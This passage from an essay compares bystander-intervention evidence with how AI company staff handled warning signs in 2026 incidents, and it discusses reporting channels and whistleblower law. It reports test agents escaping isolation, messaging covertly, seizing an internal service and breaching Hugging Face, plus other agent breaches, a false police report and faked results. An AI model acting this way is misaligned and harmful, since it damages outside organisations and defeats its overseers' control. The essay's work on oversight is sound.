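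The register now counts as bystanders some people who were not there when the patient collapsed. The national app alerts volunteers near a cardiac arrest. *Hjerteløber status juni 2026* (2026), a report from TrygFonden, the foundation behind the scheme, gives their average response time as three and a half minutes. Ambulances took a median of eight minutes in 2023. The volunteers accepted the responsibility in advance, like the people on Jones Beach who had agreed to watch a radio, and the alert tells them that something is wrong.

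### Why the Danish record is more informative

Someone who finds a relative unconscious and not breathing normally doesn't have to judge other people's intentions, unlike a student who sees a drunk woman being led upstairs. The right response is almost always to call an ambulance and start compressions. A false alarm also does much less harm than a wrong accusation at a party. There is often no crowd, since three-quarters of cardiac arrests in Denmark happen at home.

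Dansk Hjertestopregister notes that people who have taken a course can still find it hard to recognise a cardiac arrest when one happens in front of them, and recommends teaching with more realistic scenarios. If people miss signs this plain, programmes that teach much vaguer ones are unlikely to produce quick gains in noticing.

Unlike the student questionnaires, the Danish register counts opportunities to act as well as responses, and ambulance crews, not bystanders, record them. The final outcome, survival, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

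The register includes an arrest only if somebody attempts resuscitation. When a bystander starts CPR on a patient whom the ambulance crew would otherwise have pronounced dead, the register therefore gains a case, and the rate of bystander CPR rises. This can't explain most of the increase, because adding cases with bystander CPR would not reduce the number without it. Jensen's figures imply that this number fell from about 2,000 in 2005 to about 900 in 2019, even though the register covered far more arrests by then.

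### What before-and-after records cannot prove

The rise in bystander CPR is well established, but its cause is unclear. Wissenberg and colleagues conclude that a causal relationship "remains uncertain" because the initiatives overlapped. The rate may also have been rising before any of the laws. It was 21 per cent in 2001 and 27 per cent in 2005, though the two figures come from slightly different groups of patients.

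Other countries have seen increases too. *Press Release OHCAR annual report 2024*, from Ireland's health service (HSE), reports that bystander CPR there increased by 24 per cent between 2012 and 2024. Denmark's rate went from 64.0 to 75.9 per cent between 2012 and 2023, a relative rise of about 19 per cent. Without a comparable country that changed nothing, there is no way to tell how much of the Danish rise would have happened anyway.

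Statistical models can't make up for this. Jensen and colleagues found that survival was higher in years when more people took courses, and estimated that bystander CPR accounted for 39 per cent of this association, with an interval of 5 to 82 per cent. The analysis uses 15 yearly totals from a period when almost everything relevant to cardiac arrest was improving. The final models adjusted for patients' age, heart rhythm and use of defibrillators, but not for the telephone protocol.

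CPR may not account for the whole difference in survival between patients who received it from bystanders and those who didn't. Among patients whose collapse somebody witnessed, 19.4 per cent of those who received bystander CPR were alive after 30 days, compared with 6.1 per cent of the rest. But bystanders may be more likely to start CPR on patients who have only just collapsed, who have better chances anyway. Survival didn't change in 2011, when bystander CPR jumped, but even if CPR caused the whole difference between the groups, the jump should have raised survival by only about one percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from chance in about 3,000 arrests a year.

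The register and the course records also don't show whether the person who started CPR had taken a course, remembered it or was following a dispatcher's instructions. Ambulance crews could ask rescuers about this. Denmark could also have separated the effect of the driving-licence courses from other changes at the time by introducing them first in a randomly chosen half of its regions.

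## What staff of AI companies have done about warning signs

AI companies publish nothing like Denmark's register of cardiac arrests. Outsiders learn how staff responded to warning signs mostly from incidents that ended badly, as told by the companies or by people suing them. If a researcher stops a test because something looks odd and nothing further happens, nobody outside the company is likely to hear of it. Outsiders can therefore use these accounts to study how warnings get lost, but not to estimate how often it happens.

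### The weeks before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website researchers use to share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well the agents could hack. The test environment was supposed to cut them off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

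OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives the dates on which its staff saw signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | Testing continued |
| 27 June | Alert about suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call responders | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
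| 5 July | Alert after an internal service crashed; evidence that agents had taken control of it | Incident responders | They took the service offline that day; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | OpenAI staff | The next day they asked, as customers, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual activity in internal accounts | Security responders | They stopped the test and began containing the damage |
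| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Security responders | They contacted Hugging Face and made the connection; OpenAI went public on 21 July |

The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, about six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

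The June alert was ambiguous. Agents told to hack will produce suspicious activity, so tracing the alert to a hacking test gave the responders a harmless explanation. But they had also found that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move around the network, which was not part of the test. The responders had noticed the activity, were responsible for dealing with it, and could advise stopping the run. In the five-step model, they failed at the step of recognizing it as a problem.

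The signs were much plainer on 5 July, when responders to a service crash found an unauthorised administrator account. They acted within hours, but they seem to have treated it as a security hole to close, since the tests started again two days later. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' communication meant or know about the message board. An internal team had seen it in May and on-call staff had traced it in June, but the information hadn't reached the people with the authority to act on it.

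OpenAI's report doesn't explain why. Members of the May team may have assumed that others already knew, which would be diffusion of responsibility, or they may have told people in a different part of the company. OpenAI observes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so staff may have been unsure whom to tell. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the monitoring systems also failed to alert the researchers running the test, who were probably best placed to see that the messages were strange.

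KQED reports that Hugging Face's staff detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so as a possible victim.

The only independent investigation looked at the agents rather than the staff. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They say they covered 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini reports that OpenAI limited them to 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes the May sighting or anything OpenAI did after the attack, so what is known about the staff's decisions comes from the company's own account.

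The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones.

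California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack the predictable result of a company culture that put growth and speed above safety. No court has ruled on the claim. His office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. If staff do, their evidence could show whether people raised concerns in May and June and what answer they got.

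OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Like the two-challenge rule in aviation, this rule sets out in advance what staff should do if they are still unsure. It might have helped more in June than a faster alert, because an alert did reach the on-call staff and they let the test continue.

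OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That doesn't show what the people who received the page would have done, which depends largely on what they count as a false alarm. The responders in June were right that the activity came from a hacking test, and a team in the same position could still accept that as a harmless explanation and carry on.

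### Breaches that staff discovered later

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that had been researching public spending on medicines gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the files included health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached patients' records.

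Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. Staff found it in August while reviewing earlier tests because of the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled on 23 November, dates the first internal record to 12 August at the latest. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, at least 29 days after that record.

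OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation so it could give the agency a detailed account, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a summary of press coverage by the small blog Bot Mutiny. Uncertainty was also an obstacle for the anaesthetists in Raemer's trial. OpenAI could have started by asking a question, as pilots learn to do.

The warning was then delayed a second time. OpenAI sent five paragraphs to a public inbox that staff at the agency, Services Australia, checked once a day. The inbox often received hoaxes, so an email about a rogue AI system could easily look like another one. Staff read it on 11 September, informed the national cyber security authorities on 15 September and, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny, first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

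On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases in which its models act against their instructions, along with six reports. The Australian case was not among them. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting outsiders go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", on which the company intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as saying the company has learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

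Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed similar breaches on 30 July 2026. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest test was in April, about three months before the public learned of it. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

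Other incidents became public through the people they affected. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other campaign groups against five AI companies, cites press reports that an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. ABC News attributed the false report to an Anthropic model and said it concerned an unsolved murder.

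Nobody knows how many such events staff catch in time. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The company's own figure is not a count of confirmed attacks. A useful count would distinguish between cases in which an employee stepped in, cases that software stopped, and cases that staff discovered only afterwards.

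### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated safety systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who over several days had described scenes of gun violence. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting the Canadian police in 2025, decided against it and banned the account. In The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the company says that it refers users to the police only if there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning.

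What the staff advised is less certain. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some thought the police should know, others doubted that the case met the standard, and the company's leaders decided not to report it. The people suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). They also claim that the company's global affairs team overruled such advice, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

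In all these accounts, staff noticed the danger signal and discussed it, and the company declined to pass it on. If the Journal's report is right, some staff also did what bystander training teaches, by recognising a possible threat and raising it with people who could act. Leaders made the decision, using a threshold that would exclude an attack eight months away on any ordinary reading of "imminent".

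That doesn't prove the decision was unreasonable when the company made it. Many people write about violence and never commit any, and OpenAI says it has to weigh users' privacy and the distress a police visit can cause. There is no public figure for how many flagged accounts looked just as alarming but were not followed by violence. The police had also already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it, so it is unclear whether a tip from OpenAI would have changed what they did next.

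More documents could settle some of this, but OpenAI is contesting their release. It has gone to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over information, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It has also asked a California judge to keep the account's full history sealed and to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US constitution protects conversations with chatbots. The judge was due to hear a request to open the records on 17 December 2026.

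### Letters from employees

Staff who think a company isn't listening can also go public together. The best-known example followed a dispute at OpenAI. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned, was among those who refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hadn't known about the clause, and the company told former staff that it would not enforce it.

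In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two worked or had worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it mostly covers illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit themselves to four things:

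- to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics financially
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

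OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This is some evidence that staff feared retaliation, though people who sign a letter about it are likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

OpenAI's staff had acted together seven months earlier, when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and he returned within days. The two letters differ in many ways, including in what signatories risked. In November, the leader they supported was likely to return, hundreds of their colleagues were signing, and they could lose the value of their shares if the company collapsed. Signing the warning in June meant criticising an employer that most colleagues had just rallied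 behind.

In September 2024 more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign a safety bill that included whistleblower protections. He vetoed it. Another appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026. Letters like these address the rules and direction of a whole industry, and a company can take its time answering them, so they can't replace a call to someone who can stop a test that is running now.

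### Protection for whistleblowers

Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's existing general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law.

| | California | European Union | Proposed US federal law |
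|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | For breaches of the AI Act, from August 2026 | No |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| Concerns it covers | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the law itself | Breaches of the AI Act | Substantial and specific danger to the public; security lapses that could let others steal the technology; breaches of federal law |
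| Internal channel | Largest developers must have an anonymous one and send monthly updates to the person who reported | Employers with 50 or more workers must have one and reply within three months | Covers reports to superiors but requires no channel |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Its protection for reporting such risks would have covered a member of the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026 only if managing them was part of her job and she had good reason to believe the danger was on that scale. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but an agent behaving oddly in a test may not break any law. So the protection is weakest when the signal is ambiguous, which is also when an early report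 would be most useful.

European workers can be mistaken in what they report if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true, but the report must concern something the AI Act covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack. That model was for internal research, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

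After the attack, a group of state attorneys general called on OpenAI to protect its employees from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Such a letter has no legal force of its own, but it shows employees that officials want to hear from them.

### Reporting channels and staff training

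OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. It allows staff to report concerns through managers, other departments or an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation, and states that confidentiality agreements don't stop them from going to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had made its full whistleblowing policy public. The institute added that OpenAI had done so only after the press exposed its exit agreements.

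The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, let staff anonymously notify a designated officer if they thought the company was breaking those rules. Staff could report that officer's own conduct to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

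A channel of this kind suits an employee who believes that the company is breaking a rule. An engineer who finds a puzzling log file late at night instead needs to find out quickly who can judge it and who can stop the test. OpenAI is writing a protocol that comes closer to meeting that need. It will define which behaviour staff must escalate, how they and the monitoring software should do so, which teams must respond, and who may pause or end a test. If the protocol works, a team in the same position as the one in May would know whom to call.

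Even a good protocol depends on staff trusting it, and there is little public evidence on whether staff of AI companies do. Nobody seems to have surveyed them the way healthcare trainees were surveyed in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent some board members a memo calling the company's security inadequate. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the company had told him the memo was a major reason, but OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Whichever account is true, colleagues who heard only his would have had a reason to keep quiet.

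Training is the least documented part of this. California's law requires developers to inform covered employees of their rights, which they can do with a notice, and OpenAI's plan for its new protocol does not include teaching staff to recognise ambiguous signals or to challenge a colleague who wants to carry on. AI companies may well run such training internally, but none seems to have published an evaluation of it, either by questionnaire or by watching what staff do in a rehearsed incident. A rehearsal would be fairly easy to arrange, because the June alert provides a realistic scenario in which a harmless explanation turned out to be incomplete.

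## How far the evidence carries over to AI researchers

Nobody seems to have published a trial that trained AI researchers to act on warning signs and then checked whether they did. The case for training them rests on an analogy with students, nurses and pilots, which holds only if four things are true:

1. Training makes people more likely to act, including experienced people at work.
2. The obstacles that hold back other bystanders also hold back AI staff.
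3. The skills that programmes teach suit the situations AI staff face.
4. Less harm would follow if AI staff acted more often.

### Whether training would make AI staff act

Trained students reported intervening about 0.27 standard deviations more than untrained ones, and did somewhat better in the parked-car simulation. Nurses who had taken courses spoke up more in exercises. An AI company could also give its researchers much more training than a 24-minute video.

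A senior AI researcher is more like the qualified anaesthetists in Boston, whose workshop made no detectable difference, than like a first-year student. That trial could have missed a modest gain, but the results suggest that training would most help new employees, who have the least power to stop anything.

Students may go to a party every week, whereas an engineer may see a serious warning sign once in several years. The student trials support an effect of training for the first few months, so most of the benefit could be gone by the time the engineer needs it.

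### Whether the same obstacles hold them back

The usual comparison is with Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment, where students reported the smoke much less often when other people were in the room. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this finding to advanced AI. He argued that people who are worried about AI stay calm in public to avoid looking foolish, and that no future event will work like a fire alarm and make it respectable for everyone to react at once.

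Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, disagrees in *Beyond fire alarms*. She accepts that people are less cautious when others are watching, but thinks this slows a group down rather than paralysing it. In her account, somebody mentions a worry lightly, perhaps as a joke. If a listener takes it seriously, the next remark can be a little more serious, and concern grows in this way or dies out. She once heard a very loud bang while in a foreign city with colleagues. They joked about it and changed the subject, while she kept worrying and quietly looked it up on her phone.

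Grace also asks whether groups are wrong to be calmer than individuals. Three people who all doubt that some smoke is dangerous have more evidence than one person does, and they may be right to stay. Experiments can't settle this, because the smoke in them is never dangerous and the people who sat still were right that there was no fire. If a team is calm because of what its members collectively know, a programme that teaches people to distrust calm colleagues will make their judgement worse. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff mistook a partial explanation for a complete one, an error that has little to do with embarrassment.

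AI researchers are also more open about their fears than the analogy implies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers routinely discuss the odds of an AI catastrophe and put them at 10 or 20 per cent, or sometimes far higher. Employees are also willing to speak up, at least when they act together. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked for the "tools" to slow development down.

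Joining 1,300 others in an appeal is very different from interrupting a colleague, though, because a joint appeal spreads responsibility among everyone who backs it and accuses no colleague. A researcher can believe that AI may end humanity and still hesitate to tell a friend that her test looks odd, because the friend may show by the next morning that it was fine. The obstacles in the five-step model are therefore probably weak when staff talk about AI in general, but may be strong when they have doubts about a particular test. This is a guess, because no survey of AI staff has covered both situations.

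### Whether the skills fit the job

Much of what bystanders learn would be useful at an AI company. An engineer who asks "Did we mean to give this run internet access?" is raising a concern gently, as a first officer does by asking about fuel. She can also delegate by calling someone with more authority or a better understanding of the system.

University trainers can list warning signs of an assault that hardly anyone disputes, but AI companies have no such list. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first entry on the agents' message board to 12 May, when an agent left a note in a software store asking whether other agents had found a missing file. An engineer reading that note could reasonably have taken it for a clever workaround, especially because OpenAI lets agents exchange messages in some of its tests.

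*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) discusses "indications and warning", the intelligence term for signs that trouble is coming. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that very little research covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. An engineer who reads the signs correctly may therefore have no established next step, whereas a bystander at a party can fetch the host.

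Staff can agree on some warning signs without agreeing on the odds of extinction. A researcher who puts the odds at 1 per cent and one who puts them at 50 per cent can both accept that an agent meant to be isolated shouldn't be able to reach the internet. It is much harder to agree on subtler signs, such as a model that seems to behave better when it is being tested.

A lack of authority may matter more than a lack of skill. A party guest can walk over and step in, but an engineer may have no right to stop another team's test. If a course only makes her more confident, she will just be refused more often. Grace suggests an equivalent of the fire warden, an employee who monitors the safety of the company's projects and can order a team to stop work on one. She cites an experiment in which people sat through a fire alarm waiting for instructions, while those whom a warden told to leave moved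 very fast.

The employer also has a stake in how researchers respond to warning signs. OpenAI writes that its safety work after the July attack came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes the wider problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would gain from slowing down together but any that stops by itself may lose ground. A hospital loses money when a surgeon stops an operation, but it doesn't usually fall behind its competitors as a result.

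Some critics conclude that only law can change this. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. On this view, a course for employees could even do harm by letting a company appear to have dealt with a problem caused by its incentives.

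The objection about competition is strongest for large decisions, such as whether to build the next model. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work for weeks in the summer of 2026 despite the competition. Bystander training is about small decisions, such as whether to stop one test for an hour, which delays the work very little and gives no rival a useful lead. A company can improve these decisions while the race goes on.

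A company also can't meet legal deadlines for reporting incidents unless somebody inside it recognises the incident and passes it on. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that New York's new law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

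### Whether more action would mean less harm

If someone had permanently stopped OpenAI's hacking tests in late May or June, Hugging Face would probably have avoided the July attack. But people remember that warning because an attack followed. Most odd observations at an AI company presumably lead to nothing, and staff who become more willing to act will report more of those too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff notice 1,000 odd things, 5 of which are serious. They report 40 per cent of the serious ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The people who handle reports then receive about 52, of which 2 are serious, and never hear about the other 3 serious cases.

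Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, separates two things that training could change. Each observation gives the observer an impression of danger. Serious cases give stronger impressions on average, but harmless ones vary, so the two sets of impressions overlap. The observer escalates when the impression passes her personal threshold. If both sets follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, then

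$$P(\text{escalate}\mid\text{harmless})=\Phi(-t)\qquad P(\text{escalate}\mid\text{serious})=\Phi(d-t)$$

where $t$ is the threshold, $d$ is the distance between the two averages, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. The rates of 5 and 40 per cent imply that $t$ is 1.64 and $d$ is 1.39.

A programme that only makes people more willing to act lowers $t$, while one that teaches them to tell serious signs from harmless ones raises $d$ instead. The table compares the two, assuming a change of 0.27 in each case. That figure is borrowed from the students' average gain in reported intervention.

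| | Share of serious cases escalated | Serious cases escalated, out of 5 | Share of harmless cases escalated | False alarms, out of 995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 2.0 | 5% | 50 |
| More willing to act | 51% | 2.5 | 8.5% | 84 |
| Better at telling them apart | 51% | 2.5 | 5% | 50 |

Making researchers more willing to report catches about half an extra serious case and brings about 34 more false alarms, or roughly 65 for each extra serious case. Making them better at telling serious cases from harmless ones catches the same extra half a case with no more false alarms. A company could instead use that improvement to cut false alarms from 50 to 28 and still catch as many serious cases as before.

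Whether 65 false alarms are too many depends on how much work each one disrupts. If a colleague can check a report in half an hour, the 34 extra reports take 17 hours, which is trivial compared with a break-in at another company. If every report halts training for a week, managers will soon discourage reporting. So it's important that the first response to a report is a quick check that can lead to a pause, so that staff don't have to choose between silence and a shutdown.

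False alarms also make real warnings easier to overlook, as the hoaxes in the Australian agency's inbox may have done. Suppose the people who handle reports act on 80 per cent of the serious ones. If the extra false alarms cut that share to 63 per cent by making handlers more dismissive, the gain from training would disappear.

The student trials don't show whether training taught students to tell real problems from harmless situations or only made them see problems more often. Trained students got better at seeing a situation as a problem, but the questionnaires seem to ask mostly about situations that do call for action, so a student who saw danger everywhere would also score well.

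Asking a colleague may help as much as a course. If two people form independent, equally reliable impressions and go by the average, $d$ rises from 1.39 to 1.97. With false alarms still at 5 per cent, they would escalate 63 per cent of the serious cases, compared with 40 per cent for one person. Two engineers reading the same log will share some mistakes, and if their errors correlate at 0.5, the figure falls to 48 per cent. This supports Grace's point that groups can know more than individuals, but it works only if each person reaches a view before hearing the other's or checking whether the other looks worried.

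People get better at telling real dangers from false alarms when they find out which were which. An anaesthetist who suspects air in a vein may know within minutes. A researcher who stops a test may never learn whether it would have gone wrong, and for the largest dangers nobody may know for years. Grace imagines a building that some people have left because of smoke, where the fire takes a very long time to resolve. The people in the car park and those still inside start to resent each other and grow fonder of their own group. Something similar could happen to AI staff who disagree about a danger that neither group can demonstrate. Exercises with a known answer are one of the few ways to give AI staff quick feedback.

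### A programme built on this evidence

Grace comes closest to proposing bystander training for people who worry about AI. She advises them to practise voicing concerns they find embarrassing, and to respond to other people's concerns with kindness and curiosity instead of laughter. The trials suggest building the rest of the programme around practice too. Staff would read real logs, decide what to do, and send the message or make the call. OpenAI's chronology would be good material if the trainers showed only what staff could see at the time, starting with the note about the missing file.

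People who study cases known to have ended badly learn to expect a bad ending, so at least half of the logs should come from incidents that turned out to be harmless. Trainers could add invented cases. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method that engineers use to work out how a system's controls could fail. It suggests that AI companies share the resulting scenarios with governments for use in exercises. The companies' own staff could also rehearse them.

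Thresholds agreed in advance would leave staff with less to judge for themselves. Grace recommends that people state beforehand what would make them act, so that they notice if their standards slip when acting becomes awkward. She also points out that a dean who writes a fire rule for a student residence doesn't have to feel awkward each time the alarm goes off. Zhang and colleagues want China to require "frontier safety policies", in which developers commit to safety measures once a model crosses a specified threshold of dangerous capability. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI already has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

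Those thresholds are about what a model can do, but engineers also need thresholds for events, such as an isolated agent contacting an outside address. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is one example. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring tools may themselves take up to 30 minutes to raise the alert, so an agent could keep acting for about an hour even when everything works.

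How useful a threshold is also depends on who decides whether the company has crossed it. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts thought in July that the attack might put the models in a risk category for which the company's own rules required a temporary halt. If a company can dispute its red lines after the event, an engineer can't rely on them to win an argument at the time, so someone outside the project should decide whether they have been crossed.

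Each threshold also needs a person on duty who must answer and is allowed to stop the test. A role with a fixed phone number is a safer contact than a named team. Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models, days after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. The work may have continued elsewhere, but anyone trained to call that team would have needed new instructions.

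Leaders' responses would have to be visible, because colleagues can't see a confidential report. A company could publish a short internal list of recent reports and what happened to each, including the false alarms, and thank the people who sent them, with their permission. Zhang and colleagues recommend regular simulations, so that staff remember the protocols, and reviews that don't assign blame. The European code similarly states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges developers to build robust safety cultures.

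Refreshers make sense because real emergencies are rare, although no trial of bystander training has shown that they restore its effect after it fades. The Danish record suggests a cheaper supplement. Dispatchers there talk callers through CPR during the emergency, and an on-call adviser could likewise talk an engineer through what to do about a strange finding.

### Drills that come near it

Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of an Axios report from October, describes exercises in which executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies play through the aftermath of an AI disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams "work through a range of potential scenarios" and that the company doesn't treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

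According to Axios, AI companies' planning for a disaster focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, since the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. That could be sensible, but it prepares leaders to speak after a disaster and doesn't teach engineers to prevent one. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports a former OpenAI safety employee's view that the present risks come from a lack of safety culture, which aviation and nuclear power had to learn from experience. The companies may also hold practical drills that they don't publicise.

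Government exercises began earlier, in June 2024, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an unfolding event and the participants explain what they would do. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through a simulated incident and the rules for sharing information about it. The research organisation RAND has since run a series of "Day After" exercises on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on one that involves a robot insurgency.

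These exercises start when the emergency is already obvious, so participants practise coordination but skip the steps where OpenAI's staff went wrong in June. A better scenario would open with an alert that has a plausible harmless explanation, and for some groups that explanation would be true. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda, still listed AI-specific exercises and tested response playbooks as work to be done.

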